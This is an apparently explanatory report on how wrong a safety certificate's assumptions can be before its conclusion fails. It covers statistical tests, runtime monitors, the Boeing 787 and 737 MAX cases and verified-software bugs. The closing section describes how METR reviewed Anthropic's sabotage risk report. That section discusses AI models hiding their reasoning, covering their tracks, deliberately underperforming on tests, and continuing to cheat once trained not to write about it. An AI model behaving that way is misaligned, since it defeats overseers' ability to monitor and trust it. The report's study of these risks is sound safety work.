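If the confounder is redrawn, the new policy beats the old one on three of the four tasks even in the worst case. Without that assumption, the bounds can show this for only one task. The comparison is approximate because the old policy's values come from Bruns-Smith's main experiments. Part of the gap may also arise because his method, unlike theirs, also limits how strongly the confounder affects the transitions.

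Redrawing is plausible in Bruns-Smith's example of a central bank reacting to oil supply shocks, because an earthquake in one quarter does little to predict whether there will be one in the next. In medicine, the assumption is usually unreasonable, because a patient's undocumented chronic illness is still there at the next visit. An evaluator who reports a breakdown value for Γ therefore also has to say whether the calculation assumes that the confounder is redrawn.

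### Certificates with latent variables

A latent variable affects what happens, but the controller can't observe it and the log doesn't record it. Suppose a road is icy half the time, and human drivers can see the ice. On a dry road, maintaining speed is always safe, and drivers do it half the time. On ice, it would be safe only 10 percent of the time, so they never do it. Maintaining speed is therefore safe in 100 percent of the logged cases, but a controller that can't detect ice and always maintains its speed would be safe only 55 percent of the time.

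The numbers come from an abstract example in Jing and Nakahira's *Safety Certificate against Latent Variables with Partially Unidentifiable Dynamics* (2025). No finite Γ covers this case, because the odds of maintaining speed are even on a dry road and zero on ice.

The certificate uses the probability of staying safe until the end of the episode. For each action, the controller looks up this probability, assuming it takes the action now and follows a fixed reference policy afterwards. It may take only actions at least as safe as the reference policy's average. The expected probability of staying safe then never falls, so if it starts above 80 percent, it stays there. The controller always has a permitted action, because the safest action can't be less safe than the average.

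The probabilities have to describe what happens when a controller that can't see the latent variable chooses the action. One way to get them from the log is to record a mediator, a variable through which the action has its entire effect. Measured brake force could be a mediator if the driver's foot affects the car only through that force, and if ice affects the car's speed but not the force. Anti-lock brakes would violate the second condition because they reduce the force when the wheels slip.

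Jing and Nakahira still need an independence assumption, whichever method supplies the probabilities. Given the current recorded state, the latent variable must be independent of its earlier values and of all earlier states and actions. The variable is then similar to Bruns-Smith's redrawn confounder, except that its probabilities may depend on the current state. Ice that covers several kilometres of road violates this assumption, because a car that skidded a moment ago is probably still on ice, even if its recorded position and speed look normal.

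In a simulated drive with varying speed limits, their controller kept the probability of long-term safety above the required 80 percent, while a standard method that took its probabilities directly from the log did not. But the simulation redrew the road's slipperiness at every step, so the independence assumption was true. The simulation also gave their controller correct safety probabilities, so the controller didn't have to estimate them from the log. The experiment therefore shows what the certificate can do when its inputs are right, but not how much persistence in the latent variable it could tolerate.

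### What a certifier must give up

Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) proved in *Certifying Plans under Model Mismatch* that some certificates have no tolerance to compute unless someone restricts how wrong the model can be. They consider a robot policy that was trained in a simulator and outputs a fixed sequence of commands. The real robot behaves somewhat differently from the simulated one, and the only data from it are a few isolated steps. Before the robot moves, the certifier computes a tube, a set of possible states for each moment, and approves the plan if the tube avoids every obstacle.

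They call their result a trilemma. If the plan passes through a region without real data, a deterministic certifier can have at most two of these properties:

- The tube contains the robot's true path for every real system that fits the data.
- The tube has a finite width.
- The certifier assumes nothing about the simulator's error away from the data.

The proof takes a point on the plan with no data nearby and constructs two possible systems that both match all the data. Near this point, one moves the robot a distance $a$ further than expected and the other moves it $a$ less than expected. The certifier receives the same data in both cases, so it must return the same tube. A tube that contains both paths must extend at least $a$ to each side, and $a$ can be arbitrarily large.

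To be both right and useful, a certifier must therefore give up the third property or leave such plans uncertified. Huang and colleagues give up the property by requiring a limit $L$ on how quickly the simulator's error can change from one state to another, which has to come from outside the data, for example from physics. They prove that even with this limit, the tube often needs a minimum width that depends on how the plan amplifies small differences.

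The limit $L$ can also serve as a sensitivity parameter. Suppose that in the test closest to the planned speed, which was 5 metres per second slower, a robot car stopped 0.1 metres beyond the simulator's prediction. If the error changes by at most $L$ metres for each metre per second, the car will stop at most $0.1 + 5L$ metres beyond the prediction at the planned speed. With an obstacle 2.1 metres beyond the predicted stopping point, the breakdown value is $L = 0.4$. A test closer to the planned speed would raise this value.

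Huang and colleagues compared their method with a common alternative, which fits one error bound to all observations and applies it everywhere. More data from inside the observed region made the alternative less reliable outside it. For a simulated vehicle's plans outside that region, the alternative's tubes contained the true path 42 percent of the time with 25 observations and 4.5 percent with 400, because the extra observations narrowed the tubes but came from a region the plans didn't enter. With 400 observations, Huang and colleagues' own method approved 98 percent of safe plans inside the observed region and usually declined to certify plans outside it.

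The method fails if the supplied limit is wrong. In one test, the error changed about 32 times as fast as the limit allowed. The observations didn't contradict the limit, and the method approved a plan that hit the obstacle.

The trilemma applies to certifiers that must be right for every system that fits the data. Conformal methods avoid it by giving only a probabilistic guarantee, but they need many complete runs and the assumption that future runs will resemble them.

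### The choice of distance

The breakdown value depends on how the evaluator measures the violation. For the conformal certificate that can fall from 95 to 90 percent coverage, the tolerance could be any of these:

| Measure of the change from tests to deployment | Tolerance | Snow rises from 1% to 4% of trips | Motorways rise from 50% to 80% of trips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total variation distance | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.30 |
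| Kullback–Leibler divergence | 0.021 | 0.026 | 0.19 |
| Largest factor by which any situation becomes more common | 2 | 4 | 1.6 |

The Kullback–Leibler divergence is the average, over deployment cases, of the logarithm of the ratio between each case's frequency in deployment and its frequency in tests. The change in snow is within the tolerance only on the first measure, and the change in motorway driving only on the third. Meeting any one tolerance is enough, so coverage stays at or above 90 percent in both cases. An evaluator who used only one measure would have rejected one of the two certificates unnecessarily.

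In *Robust Validation*, Cauchois, Gupta and colleagues (2020) construct prediction sets that keep their coverage for every deployment distribution within a chosen divergence of the test distribution. They also estimate from data how large a shift to expect. This estimate helps with choosing a tolerance only if future shifts resemble the ones in the data.

A conformal guarantee depends only on whether the new error is below a threshold, so it can also use a less strict measure, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance. This is the largest difference between two distributions in the probability of being at or below any given value. Suppose errors in tests are equally likely to be any even number of millimetres from 0 to 198, and errors in deployment any odd number from 1 to 199. The total variation distance is 1, its maximum, but the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance is only 0.01, so coverage falls by at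 most one percentage point. *On a Probability Inequality for Order Statistics* (2026) proves coverage bounds with this distance and notes that they are generally tighter than those with total variation.

Even the same symbol can refer to different scales. Namkoong and colleagues' Γ compares the odds of an action under two values of the confounder, while Bruns-Smith's compares the odds under one value with the average. Bruns-Smith notes that Namkoong's Γ grows roughly like the square of his own, so a tolerance of 4 on Namkoong's scale may be no better than a tolerance of 2 on his.

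### Implausible worst cases and joint violations

A certificate can remain true far beyond its breakdown value, because the worst case may be very unlikely. For the hospital's drug, the worst case occurs only if what the doctors noticed separated the patients who would survive from those who would die as sharply as Γ allows.

Evaluators can exclude some of these cases if they know what kind of change to expect. *Not all distributional shifts are equal* (2024) separates changes in the inputs, such as more trips in snow, from changes in how inputs lead to outcomes, such as worn tyres that make snow more dangerous. Treating the two separately gives more efficient predictions than guarding against the worst combination of both, but it requires another assumption about which kinds of change are possible.

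Violations of two assumptions can add up, as on a breakdown frontier. Suppose that the two safeguards each fail 1 percent of the time in tests, and that deployment differs from the tests by a total variation distance $d$. In the worst case, the joint failure rate in deployment is

$$0.0001 + 0.0099\rho + d.$$

With a limit of 0.001 on the joint failure rate, the certificate tolerates a correlation of 0.091 if deployment exactly matches the tests, or a distance of 0.0009 between deployment and the tests if the safeguards are independent. A correlation of 0.06 or a distance of 0.0006 would be well within tolerance alone, but together they raise the joint failure rate to 0.0013, which exceeds the limit.

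Adding a second assumption can also raise the breakdown value of the first. In Bruns-Smith's 16-state task, when he limited only Γ, the new policy's advantage was no longer guaranteed once Γ passed a value below 3. When he also assumed that the confounder changes the odds of any transition by at most a factor of 2, the advantage was guaranteed at every Γ he tried, up to 10. This higher tolerance is valid only if the second assumption is true.

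## Can data show that an assumed structure is wrong?

Data can expose many false structural assumptions, but they are hardest to detect in very reliable systems. Components that seldom fail also seldom fail together, so detecting a dependence between their failures takes a huge number of runs. Other violations cannot be detected from the data unless the evaluator makes further assumptions.

### Rare joint failures

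Suppose an evaluator runs two safeguards on the same cases, knows how often each one fails, and wants to know whether they fail independently. The last column of this table gives the number of runs needed for a 95 percent chance of detecting a correlation of 0.1, with at most a 5 percent chance of a false alarm:

| Each safeguard fails | Both fail, if independent | Both fail, at correlation 0.1 | Runs needed |
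|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 900 | 5,800 |
| 0.1% | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 |
| 0.01% | 1 in 100 million | 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 |

With safeguards that fail 1 percent of the time, the evaluator has to see three joint failures, because one or two could be chance. With the more reliable safeguards, a single joint failure is enough evidence but takes much longer to appear. From the top row to the bottom row, the error from assuming independence grows from a factor of 11 to a factor of 1,000, and detecting it takes about 50 times as many runs.

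If two safeguards each fail once in 10,000 cases and their failures have a correlation of 0.1, there is a 74 percent chance that 30,000 runs of the pair will include no joint failure.

The evaluator could instead test the second safeguard only on cases that the first one misses. The second would fail on about 10 percent of them, so 29 such cases would probably be enough. But if the first safeguard misses one case in 10,000, finding 29 misses would take about 290,000 runs. Choosing hard cases would speed this up and could show that the safeguards share a weakness, but not how often that weakness matters in use.

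Two safeguards may be dependent even if a test finds no significant dependence. Suppose each fails in 1 percent of runs, and they fail together once in 1,000 runs. If they were independent, at least one joint failure would occur in about 10 percent of such tests, so the result isn't significant at the usual 5 percent level. But the 95 percent upper bound on the joint failure rate is 0.47 percent, 47 times the rate under independence. A certificate should therefore use this upper bound rather than rely on the lack of a significant result.

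### Why conditional independence is harder to test

Many certificates, including those based on factored models, assume independence only under given conditions.

Plain independence is easy to test. The evaluator counts the joint failures, then randomly re-pairs the first component's results with the second's many times, counting again each time. Re-pairing removes any dependence but leaves each component's failure rate unchanged. The evaluator rejects independence if the real count is higher than in 95 percent of the re-pairings. If the components are independent, this test wrongly rejects independence at most 5 percent of the time. To test independence given a condition with only a few values, such as fog or no fog, the evaluator can re-pair the results separately for each value.

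If the condition is continuous, such as visibility in metres, no two days have exactly the same value, so there are no matching days to shuffle. Shah and Peters (2018), in *The Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing and the Generalised Covariance Measure*, proved that no other method solves this problem without further assumptions. If a test wrongly rejects conditional independence at most 5 percent of the time for every continuous distribution, it also rejects at most 5 percent of the time when conditional independence is false, whatever the form of the dependence and however large the sample. An evaluator could detect dependence just as well by ignoring the data and rejecting at random 5 percent of the time. The result also covers yes-or-no outcomes, such as whether each of two sensors failed, as long as the condition is continuous.

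*On the Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing In Practice* (He, Pogodin and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which two quantities are each the sum of random noise and the thirtieth decimal place of a third number. The two quantities have a correlation of 0.89, which appears unrelated to the third number. Yet they are independent given that number, because its thirtieth decimal place explains the whole correlation. Any apparent dependence could have a similar explanation, so a test that must never mistake such a case for real dependence can't detect real dependence either.

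An engineer would reasonably dismiss the idea that the thirtieth decimal place of the visibility controls two sensors, by assuming from outside the data that similar conditions lead to similar behaviour. This assumption lets the evaluator group days with similar visibility and shuffle within the groups. *Local permutation tests for conditional independence* (2026) lists other assumptions that make testing possible, such as knowing the distribution of one variable given the condition. *Testing conditional independence under isotonicity* (2025) assumes a consistent direction, such as a sensor's errors tending to grow as visibility falls.

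Shah and Peters propose predicting each sensor's error from the visibility and checking whether the unexplained parts of the errors rise and fall together. This works if the predictions improve quickly enough with more data. The test can miss a dependence that cancels out, such as errors that go in the same direction in bright light and in opposite directions in dim light. He et al. found that inaccurate predictions are a main reason tests of this type raise false alarms. A poor prediction leaves some of the effect of visibility in both unexplained parts, where it looks like dependence. Tuning the test to detect more kinds of dependence tended to make the false alarms worse.

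Sutherland (2026), in *Conditional Independence Is Not (Quite) Pointwise Testable*, proved that a test will detect some dependences barely more than 5 percent of the time, no matter how much data it gets, even if its error rate for each distribution only has to settle at 5 percent eventually. Some statisticians had hoped that this weaker requirement would avoid the impossibility result. There are tests that eventually detect every dependence above a chosen strength, but no single sample size is enough to detect all such dependences.

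### Learning the structure from data

An algorithm can try to learn the structure from data instead of testing an assumed one. *Learning Factor Graphs in Polynomial Time & Sample Complexity* (Abbeel, Koller and Ng, 2005) writes the joint distribution as a product of factors that each involve at most $k$ variables. For every small group of variables, the algorithm looks for a Markov blanket, a set of other variables that contains all the information the rest of the system has about the group. It tries every set of up to $b$ variables and picks the one that leaves the least uncertainty about the group. Then it estimates the group's factor and drops factors that make almost no difference.

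If the true distribution $Q$ also has factors with more than $k$ variables, the learned distribution $\tilde P$ is wrong, but only to a limited extent. Provided that no Markov blanket is larger than $b$, and given enough data,

$$D(Q\,\|\,\tilde P) + D(\tilde P\,\|\,Q) \;\le\; J\varepsilon + 2\sum_{j\ \text{missed}} \max\big|\log f_j\big|.$$

Here $D$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, $J$ is the number of factors small enough to learn, and ε is the permitted sampling error per factor. Each missed factor $f_j$ adds at most a constant that depends on the strength of the interaction. More data reduce only the first term. Abbeel and colleagues call this graceful degradation and expect the loss to be small when most interactions involve few variables.

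A good overall fit is not enough for a safety certificate, however. Suppose two safeguards each fail 1 percent of the time, their failures have a correlation of 0.1, and a learned model treats them as independent. The model understates the probability of joint failure by a factor of 11, but the two divergences add up to only 0.0026, about the same as for mistaking a fair coin for one that lands heads 52.5 percent of the time. A learner restricted to pairs of components would also miss a dependence that appears only among three, as in the witness distribution.

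Here too, rare failures increase the number of samples that guarantees the result. This number grows like $\gamma^{-6(k+b)}$, where γ is the smallest probability that any variable takes a particular value given all the others. With $k=2$ and $b=1$, making failures ten times rarer multiplies it by $10^{18}$. This bound is extremely pessimistic, since detecting dependence between two known safeguards takes only about ten times as many runs when failures are ten times rarer. Abbeel and colleagues also think the algorithm is unlikely to be practical in its current form, because it has to try every combination of groups and blankets.

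### Monitoring assumptions in use

Some assumptions concern conditions that only deployment can reveal, such as whether a vehicle's steering still works as it did when engineers verified its controller. Ruchkin, Cleaveland and colleagues (2021), in *Confidence Composition for Monitors of Verification Assumptions*, proposed a three-step method for such cases:

1. Prove that the system is safe if certain assumptions hold.
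2. Build a monitor for each assumption that estimates the probability that it holds, and calibrate it on past runs, so that an estimate of 80 percent is right about 80 percent of the time.
3. Combine the estimates into one confidence that the proof applies.

One test of this approach used a simulated underwater vehicle that inspects a pipeline. The proof assumed that the vehicle's position and heading were within a certain region, and that it moved as its model predicted. In a third of the runs, a stuck fin could make the second assumption false. One monitor tracked the vehicle's likely position and heading, and the other checked whether the last four observations fitted the model. The combined confidence was the product of the two monitors' estimates.

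When at least one assumption was false, the vehicle stayed safe only 6 percent of the time. When a random safe moment was compared with a random unsafe one, the combined confidence was higher for the safe moment 82 percent of the time, compared with 80 and 66 percent for the separate monitors. But in its worst range, it overstated the chance of safety by about 18 percentage points. Ruchkin and colleagues therefore suggest using such monitors for early warning, not for the final decision about safety.

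Multiplying the estimates assumes that the assumptions hold or fail independently of each other. Ruchkin and colleagues call the product conservative "unless the assumptions share a cause of violations". That exception is right if safety requires only one of two assumptions to hold, as when either of two sensors is enough. But their vehicle needs both assumptions to hold, so a shared cause makes the product too low, which errs on the side of safety.

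A monitor can also check the certificate itself. *Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically* (2025) describes a monitor that verifies a neural controller's certificate only for the states the system could reach in the near future, instead of for all states in advance. But a monitor can't directly observe some of the properties that engineers verify at design time, as *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) points out.

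### Betting tests

An ordinary statistical test assumes that the sample size was fixed in advance. If a team checks the results after every run and stops at the first significant one, its risk of a false result grows with each check. A betting test avoids this problem. The tester starts with 1 unit of imaginary money and bets against a hypothesis, at odds that would be fair or unfavorable to the tester if the hypothesis were true. When the hypothesis is true, the chance that the money ever reaches 20 units is at most 1 in 20, by a theorem Jean Ville published in 1939. The tester can therefore check the results after every run and stop at any time.

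Suppose a certificate says that two safeguards fail together on at most 1 in 10,000 cases. A tester who suspects that their failures have a correlation of 0.1 can choose a bet that multiplies the tester's money by 10.9 after each joint failure and loses about 0.1 percent on every other case. Two joint failures within about 1,800 cases would raise the alarm. For safeguards that each fail once in 10,000 cases, a similar bet would usually raise the alarm at the first joint failure, but that failure may be the accident the safeguards should have prevented.

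Bhardwaj and colleagues use betting to certify reliability. The tester bets against the hypothesis that the system succeeds at most a share $p_0$ of the time, and issues a certificate if the money reaches 20. In their counterexample, perfectly dependent runs break the guarantee. Here $p_0$ is 50 percent, each success multiplies the money by 1.5, each failure halves it, and a single coin flip decides whether every run succeeds or every run fails.

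For example, a warehouse robot might always succeed on a dry floor and always fail on a wet one. If the floor is dry on half of all days, the robot's success rate is 50 percent, and a certificate that claims more is false. But on a dry day, the money reaches $1.5^8 = 25.6$ after eight runs, which is enough for a certificate. A tester who picks a day at random therefore issues a false certificate half the time, even though the nominal error rate is 5 percent.

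The theorem's stricter hypothesis excludes this case. Given all earlier outcomes, the chance that the next run succeeds must be at most $p_0$. After one success on a dry floor, that chance is 100 percent. The runs may otherwise depend on each other in any way, so a fault that only lowers the chance of success doesn't violate the condition. But if $p_0$ is an average over good and bad periods, the condition can fail during the good ones. This can't be detected from a dry day's record, because a robot that works on any floor would produce the same one.

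### Auditing a certificate while the system runs

The same method can audit a barrier certificate. The certificate gives every state a danger score that is never negative, is at least 1 in unsafe states, and on average doesn't rise from one step to the next. If all three conditions hold, the chance of ever reaching an unsafe state is at most the score of the starting state. A robot that starts in a state with a score of 0.05 will stay safe with a probability of at least 95 percent. When a neural network learns the score from data, the third condition may be false from the start, or become false when the environment changes.

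*Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates* (Cao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tests certificates by betting on rises in the score while the system runs. With valid certificates on two simulated systems, no starting state had a false-alarm rate above 0.9 percent; the permitted rate was 5 percent. With invalid certificates, the alarm rate exceeded 5 percent for about 80 percent of starting states.

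Another test used a robot arm under a learned policy, with faults such as rotated commands or a constant push. Without the monitor, the arm left its permitted workspace in 83 of 180 runs. When the monitor's alarm stopped the arm automatically, this fell to 19. That result used a lower alarm threshold early in each run, which raised the guaranteed limit on false alarms from 10 to 27 percent. With the standard threshold, the arm left the workspace in 40 runs. In some runs, it left within 35 to 39 steps, before there was enough evidence to trigger an alarm.

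An alarm doesn't always mean that the system is in danger. In one simulation with added noise, 47 percent of runs raised an alarm, but none became unsafe. The certificate may also be wrong in states that the system hasn't visited, so the absence of an alarm doesn't prove that the certificate is valid.

### Before deployment, in use, or not at all

When data can expose a violation depends on how often it shows up and on what the evaluator records:

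| Violation | When data can expose it | What it takes |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards that fail 1% of the time have correlation 0.1 | Before deployment | About 5,800 runs of both on the same cases |
| Two sensors depend on each other in fog | Before deployment | Enough runs in fog, and a record of the weather |
| Safeguards that fail 0.01% of the time have correlation 0.1 | Often only in use | About 300,000 runs of both on the same cases |
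| Deployment conditions differ from the tests | Only in use | A monitor that observes what changed |
| Doctors chose treatments for reasons they didn't record | Not from the existing records | New measurements, or treatments assigned at random |
| Every test run took place on a dry floor | Not from those runs | Runs on wet floors |

A simulator can sometimes produce 300,000 runs with little effort before deployment, but those runs contain only the shared causes of failure that its developers thought to include.

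## What do safety reports say today about their own assumptions?

Some safety reports now list the assumptions behind their conclusions, but they rarely quantify how wrong an assumption could be before the conclusion fails. Aircraft makers have written such reports for much longer than AI developers, and are expected under their guidelines to state and justify each assumption. Even so, two Boeing aircraft types entered service with safety assessments that rested on false assumptions.

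### The Boeing 787 battery

On January 7, 2013, cleaners noticed smoke in the cabin of a Boeing 787 parked at a gate in Boston. An internal short circuit had overheated one of the eight cells in a lithium-ion battery, the heat had spread to the other seven, and the battery was burning. Nine days later, a battery of the same model failed on a flight in Japan. The crew made an emergency landing, and regulators grounded the 787.

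The US National Transportation Safety Board's accident report, *Auxiliary Power Unit Battery Fire* (2014), found that Boeing had assumed a short circuit inside one battery cell would not cause the next to fail. Boeing did not identify this assumption in its safety assessment. It expected the short-circuited cell to release smoke at worst, so it treated overcharging as the only possible cause of a fire. It then required that overcharging happen at most once in a billion flight hours, which limits the risk of fire only if nothing else can start one.

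The main evidence for the assumption was a single test from November 2006. The battery's manufacturer, GS Yuasa, drove a steel nail through one cell of a preproduction battery. The cell released smoke and its neighbours grew hotter, but they did not fail. After the fires, American and Japanese investigators ran similar tests under other conditions:

| Nail test | Temperature | Battery case grounded, as on the aircraft | Failure spread to other cells |
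|---|---|---|---|
| GS Yuasa, 2006 | about 10–15 °C | No | No |
| Japanese investigators | 30 °C | No | No |
| Japanese investigators | 30 °C | Yes | Yes |
| Japanese investigators | 70 °C | Yes | Yes |
| American investigators | 70 °C | No | Yes |

In these few tests, the failure spread if the battery was at its maximum operating temperature of 70 °C or had an aircraft-like connection. The 2006 test had neither. In 2009, a cell failed by accident during a laboratory test without affecting the others, but the NTSB argued that this should not have counted as confirmation because the test was not designed to examine spreading.

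A battery fire had to be rarer than once in a billion flight hours, and Boeing predicted that a cell would vent (release gas or smoke) once in 10 million flight hours. To meet the requirement at that rate, at most one venting in a hundred could lead to a fire. Showing this with 95 percent confidence takes about 300 tests, with the failure spreading in none of them. At that confidence, a single such test rules out only rates above 95 percent.

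The predicted venting rate was also wrong. The 787 fleet had flown fewer than 52,000 hours when the second battery failed, so cells had vented at about 385 times the predicted rate. If the prediction had been right, the chance of two ventings in that time would have been about 1 in 74,000. The errors also compound, because at the observed rate, the fleet could have stayed within the limit on fires only if no more than about one venting in 38,000 started a fire.

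GS Yuasa had based the prediction on about 14,000 similar cells in industrial use, none of which had failed. That may well have been enough data, since 14,000 cells in continuous use would accumulate the hours needed for such a prediction in about two years. But the prediction also required aircraft and industrial cells to work under similar conditions. The NTSB found no documented analysis comparing the two, although aircraft cells face conditions that industrial cells don't, such as changes in altitude.

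Guidelines from the time of the certification covered most of this. Under one, engineers were supposed to state their assumptions explicitly, support them with data and pass them on to the people who needed them. A draft circular from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the American regulator, called for extra caution wherever engineers could not fully justify a critical assumption. Boeing used that draft as guidance, but several reviewers at Boeing and the FAA missed the problem. The available minutes of their monthly meetings contain no discussion of the assumption.

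The NTSB recommended that the FAA train its engineers to check whether manufacturers identify and justify their assumptions, data sources and methods. It also recommended requiring manufacturers to discuss their key assumptions at planning meetings and show how each one connects a safety rule to the tests meant to demonstrate compliance. The 787's documents showed no traceable connection between the rule against uncontrolled overheating and the assumption that a failing battery cell would not affect its neighbours. The NTSB thought that if they had, reviewers would probably have noticed that no test covered that assumption.

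Boeing's redesign added insulation between the cells and put the battery in a steel enclosure with a duct to the outside of the aircraft. The enclosure is meant to protect the aircraft even if all the cells fail, so safety no longer depends on the original assumption. The industry guideline recommends this kind of redesign as an alternative to proving an assumption that could be dangerous if wrong.

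### Pilots and simultaneous alarms on the 737 MAX

Boeing made assumptions about what a 737 MAX crew would do if the aircraft's software pushed the nose down by mistake. These assumptions were consistent with FAA guidance, and the company used them for all its models.

Boeing had added that software because the MAX's new engines tended to raise the nose in some conditions. When a sensor showed that the nose was too high relative to the oncoming air, the software lowered it by moving the horizontal stabilizer, a small wing at the tail. One of the aircraft's two sensors read about 20 degrees too high on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and about 59 degrees too high on an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. The software pushed the nose down repeatedly on both flights, and both aircraft crashed, killing 346 people.

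The NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process*, from September 2019, lists four of the assumptions:

- Pilots would easily recognize the fault and could counteract it with the normal controls.
- Doing so would take no exceptional skill or strength.
- They would act immediately to reduce the force needed on the controls.
- They would follow the procedure they had memorized for such a failure.

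On this basis, Boeing classed the fault as "major", two levels below "catastrophic". It had also tested pilots in a simulator by moving the stabilizer as the software would, regardless of the cause.

That test omitted the other effects of a faulty sensor, which include shaking the pilot's control column, as happens before a stall, and setting off warnings that the airspeed and altitude readings disagree. Boeing had assumed that the pilots' response to a given stabilizer movement was statistically independent of its cause. But the faulty sensor that created the emergency also made it harder to diagnose.

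The crew on the Lion Air aircraft's previous flight had faced the same fault and showed that the response Boeing expected was possible. They eventually switched off the motor that moved the stabilizer and landed safely, after working through three checklists. But none of the three crews that faced the fault behaved as Boeing had assumed. The NTSB's chairman, Robert Sumwalt, spoke of "a gap between the assumptions used to certify the MAX" and what those crews experienced.

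A tolerance for this kind of assumption would be the share of crews that may respond too late or wrongly. If, for illustration, a sensor fails in this way once in a million flight hours and a resulting crash may happen at most once in a billion hours, that share is at most one crew in a thousand. This fault is known to have occurred on three flights, and two of the crews lost control. A simulator study with a few dozen pilots could not have confirmed a failure rate of one in a thousand, but it could have ruled out a rate near two in three if the simulator produced all the alarms.

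The NTSB recommended that manufacturers examine how all the alerts that could accompany a fault affect pilots, on the 737 MAX and on other airliners. It also recommended that the FAA develop methods for testing assumptions about pilots and use them to re-examine the assumptions its own guidance permits. In 2002, a joint study by the FAA and industry had reported that there was no way to estimate how likely pilots were to make errors with a particular design. By 2019, the NTSB thought better methods probably existed, but certification did not require them.

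### Bugs in proven software

False assumptions also cause failures in software that comes with a mathematical proof. A distributed system runs on several servers so that it can survive the loss of one. Such systems are hard to program because messages between servers can arrive late, twice or not at all, so some programmers write a proof that the program meets its specification and have a computer check it.

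In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (2017), Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues report finding 16 bugs in three such systems, IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar. They spent more than eight months looking for mistakes in the protocols that the proofs covered but found none.

| Location of the bugs | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Code that connects the proven program to the network and the disk | 11 | The program assumed that a request always arrives in one piece, and crashed when it received only part of one |
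| Specification | 2 | A check that should have detected errors could never fail |
| Tools that check the proofs | 3 | A tool could accept incorrect programs |

The assumptions behind these bugs were often simple. Chapar's servers relied on the network to deliver each message exactly once, but used a type of connection that doesn't guarantee this. If an old message arrived a second time, the server could overwrite newer data with it. When Verdi saved a new copy of its data, it erased the old copy before the new one was safely on the disk, so a crash between those two steps destroyed the data.

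IronFleet's developers disputed one of the specification bugs. Its servers ignored duplicate requests, as users of such systems generally expect, but the specification did not require them to. Fonseca and colleagues disabled this protection by changing seven lines of code, and the program still passed verification. The developers replied that they had known about this and had never meant their guarantee to include the protection, and they added a comment to the code saying so.

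Three of Verdi's bugs show how wrong a hidden assumption can be before the system fails. All three appear when a server that was offline has to catch up. The original code assumed that the missing data would fit into one message of limited size. A server that had missed about 200 requests crashed when it received them. When a server had missed about 2,500, the server sending the data stopped responding to users. After the developers fixed both problems, Fonseca and colleagues found a third, which crashed the sending server when the other had missed more than 500,000 requests. This last bug was in code generated from the proven program itself, but the proof did not cover how much memory the program needed.

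Those thresholds are breakdown values, but Fonseca and colleagues had to find them by testing. The connecting code and specifications are short, typically a few hundred lines, so testing them is much easier than testing everything the proof relies on. The tools they built for this testing detect 13 of the 16 bugs.

The three systems were research prototypes. The search left out the operating system and the hardware, so other false assumptions may remain there. The proofs were still valuable, because mature systems without proofs have many bugs in their protocols, which are the hardest part to get right.

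Some newer proofs come with a more explicit scope. In October 2026, Anthropic and the company Theorem published proofs about the compiled code of 123 widely used software libraries, which the AI model Claude had written. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) presents them as a way to guarantee that software is free of certain bugs. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the guarantee is that a program exits normally, without a crash or a memory error, under these conditions:

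- The input enters the library through one of 239 specified entry points.
- The input is smaller than 64 megabytes.
- The program runs in an environment that matches a model of a RISC-V processor and the Linux operating system.

A user can check the first two conditions directly. Someone who needs to process a 70-megabyte file knows the proof doesn't apply, whereas Verdi's users had no way to know about the limit of 200 requests. The proofs are about compiled code, so they also don't depend on the compiler, which translates source code into instructions for the processor.

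The third condition is harder to check, because it is the kind of assumption that failed in Verdi and Chapar. If the real operating system behaves differently from the model, the proof may not apply, and the user might not notice. The 64-megabyte limit marks only where the proof ends, and a program may still work with much larger files.

### What the EU asks AI developers to report

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI models, which the European Commission published in July 2025, asks for something similar. Signing is voluntary, and developers who sign can use the code to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The code's chapter on safety and security applies to the most advanced models. For each of these, the developer has to send the EU's AI Office a Model Report explaining why the risks are acceptable.

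The explanation must describe the developer's safety margins. These must allow for sources of error such as tests that miss some of what a model can do, improvements in its abilities after testing, and safeguards that users get around. The developer must also list the reasonably foreseeable conditions under which the justification would no longer hold.

Together, these requirements come close to requiring a breakdown value. For example, if a developer treats a model as dangerous when it scores 50 percent on some test, and the model scores 30, the developer could report that the conclusion holds as long as the test understates the model's ability by less than 20 points. But the code doesn't prescribe a unit or a minimum size for the margin, so a developer could describe it in words, and could list conditions without stating how far the model is from any of them. Under these requirements, Boeing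 would have had to state that a failing battery cell must not affect its neighbours, but not that at most one venting in a hundred could start a fire.

### Reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

In 2025, Anthropic published a report on the risk that its models Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 would commit sabotage, meaning harmful actions on their own initiative that could contribute to a catastrophe. It concluded that the risk was very low but not negligible. The argument considered nine ways in which sabotage could happen and rested on three general claims about Opus 4:

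- It is unreliable at very complex tasks.
- It can't reliably hide its reasoning or cover its tracks when working on complex tasks.
- It is unlikely to have dangerous goals that stay the same from one conversation to the next.

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, reviewed the argument with access to unpublished material. According to its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR sent Anthropic a checklist of ten assumptions that METR expected its own assessment to depend on. Anthropic had to say whether it could confirm each one and explain why. For example, METR asked Anthropic to confirm that nobody had trained the model in a way that would secretly reduce a dangerous ability, and that monitoring had never caught the model deliberately doing badly on tests.

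Another item concerned the model's chain of thought, the text in which it reasons before it answers. Reading this text can reveal bad intentions only if training hasn't taught the model to leave them out. A model penalized for writing about cheating might stop writing about it but continue to cheat. Anthropic first answered that its training had put negligible pressure of this kind on the chain of thought. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked again, found that the pressure may not have been negligible, and revised parts of the report.

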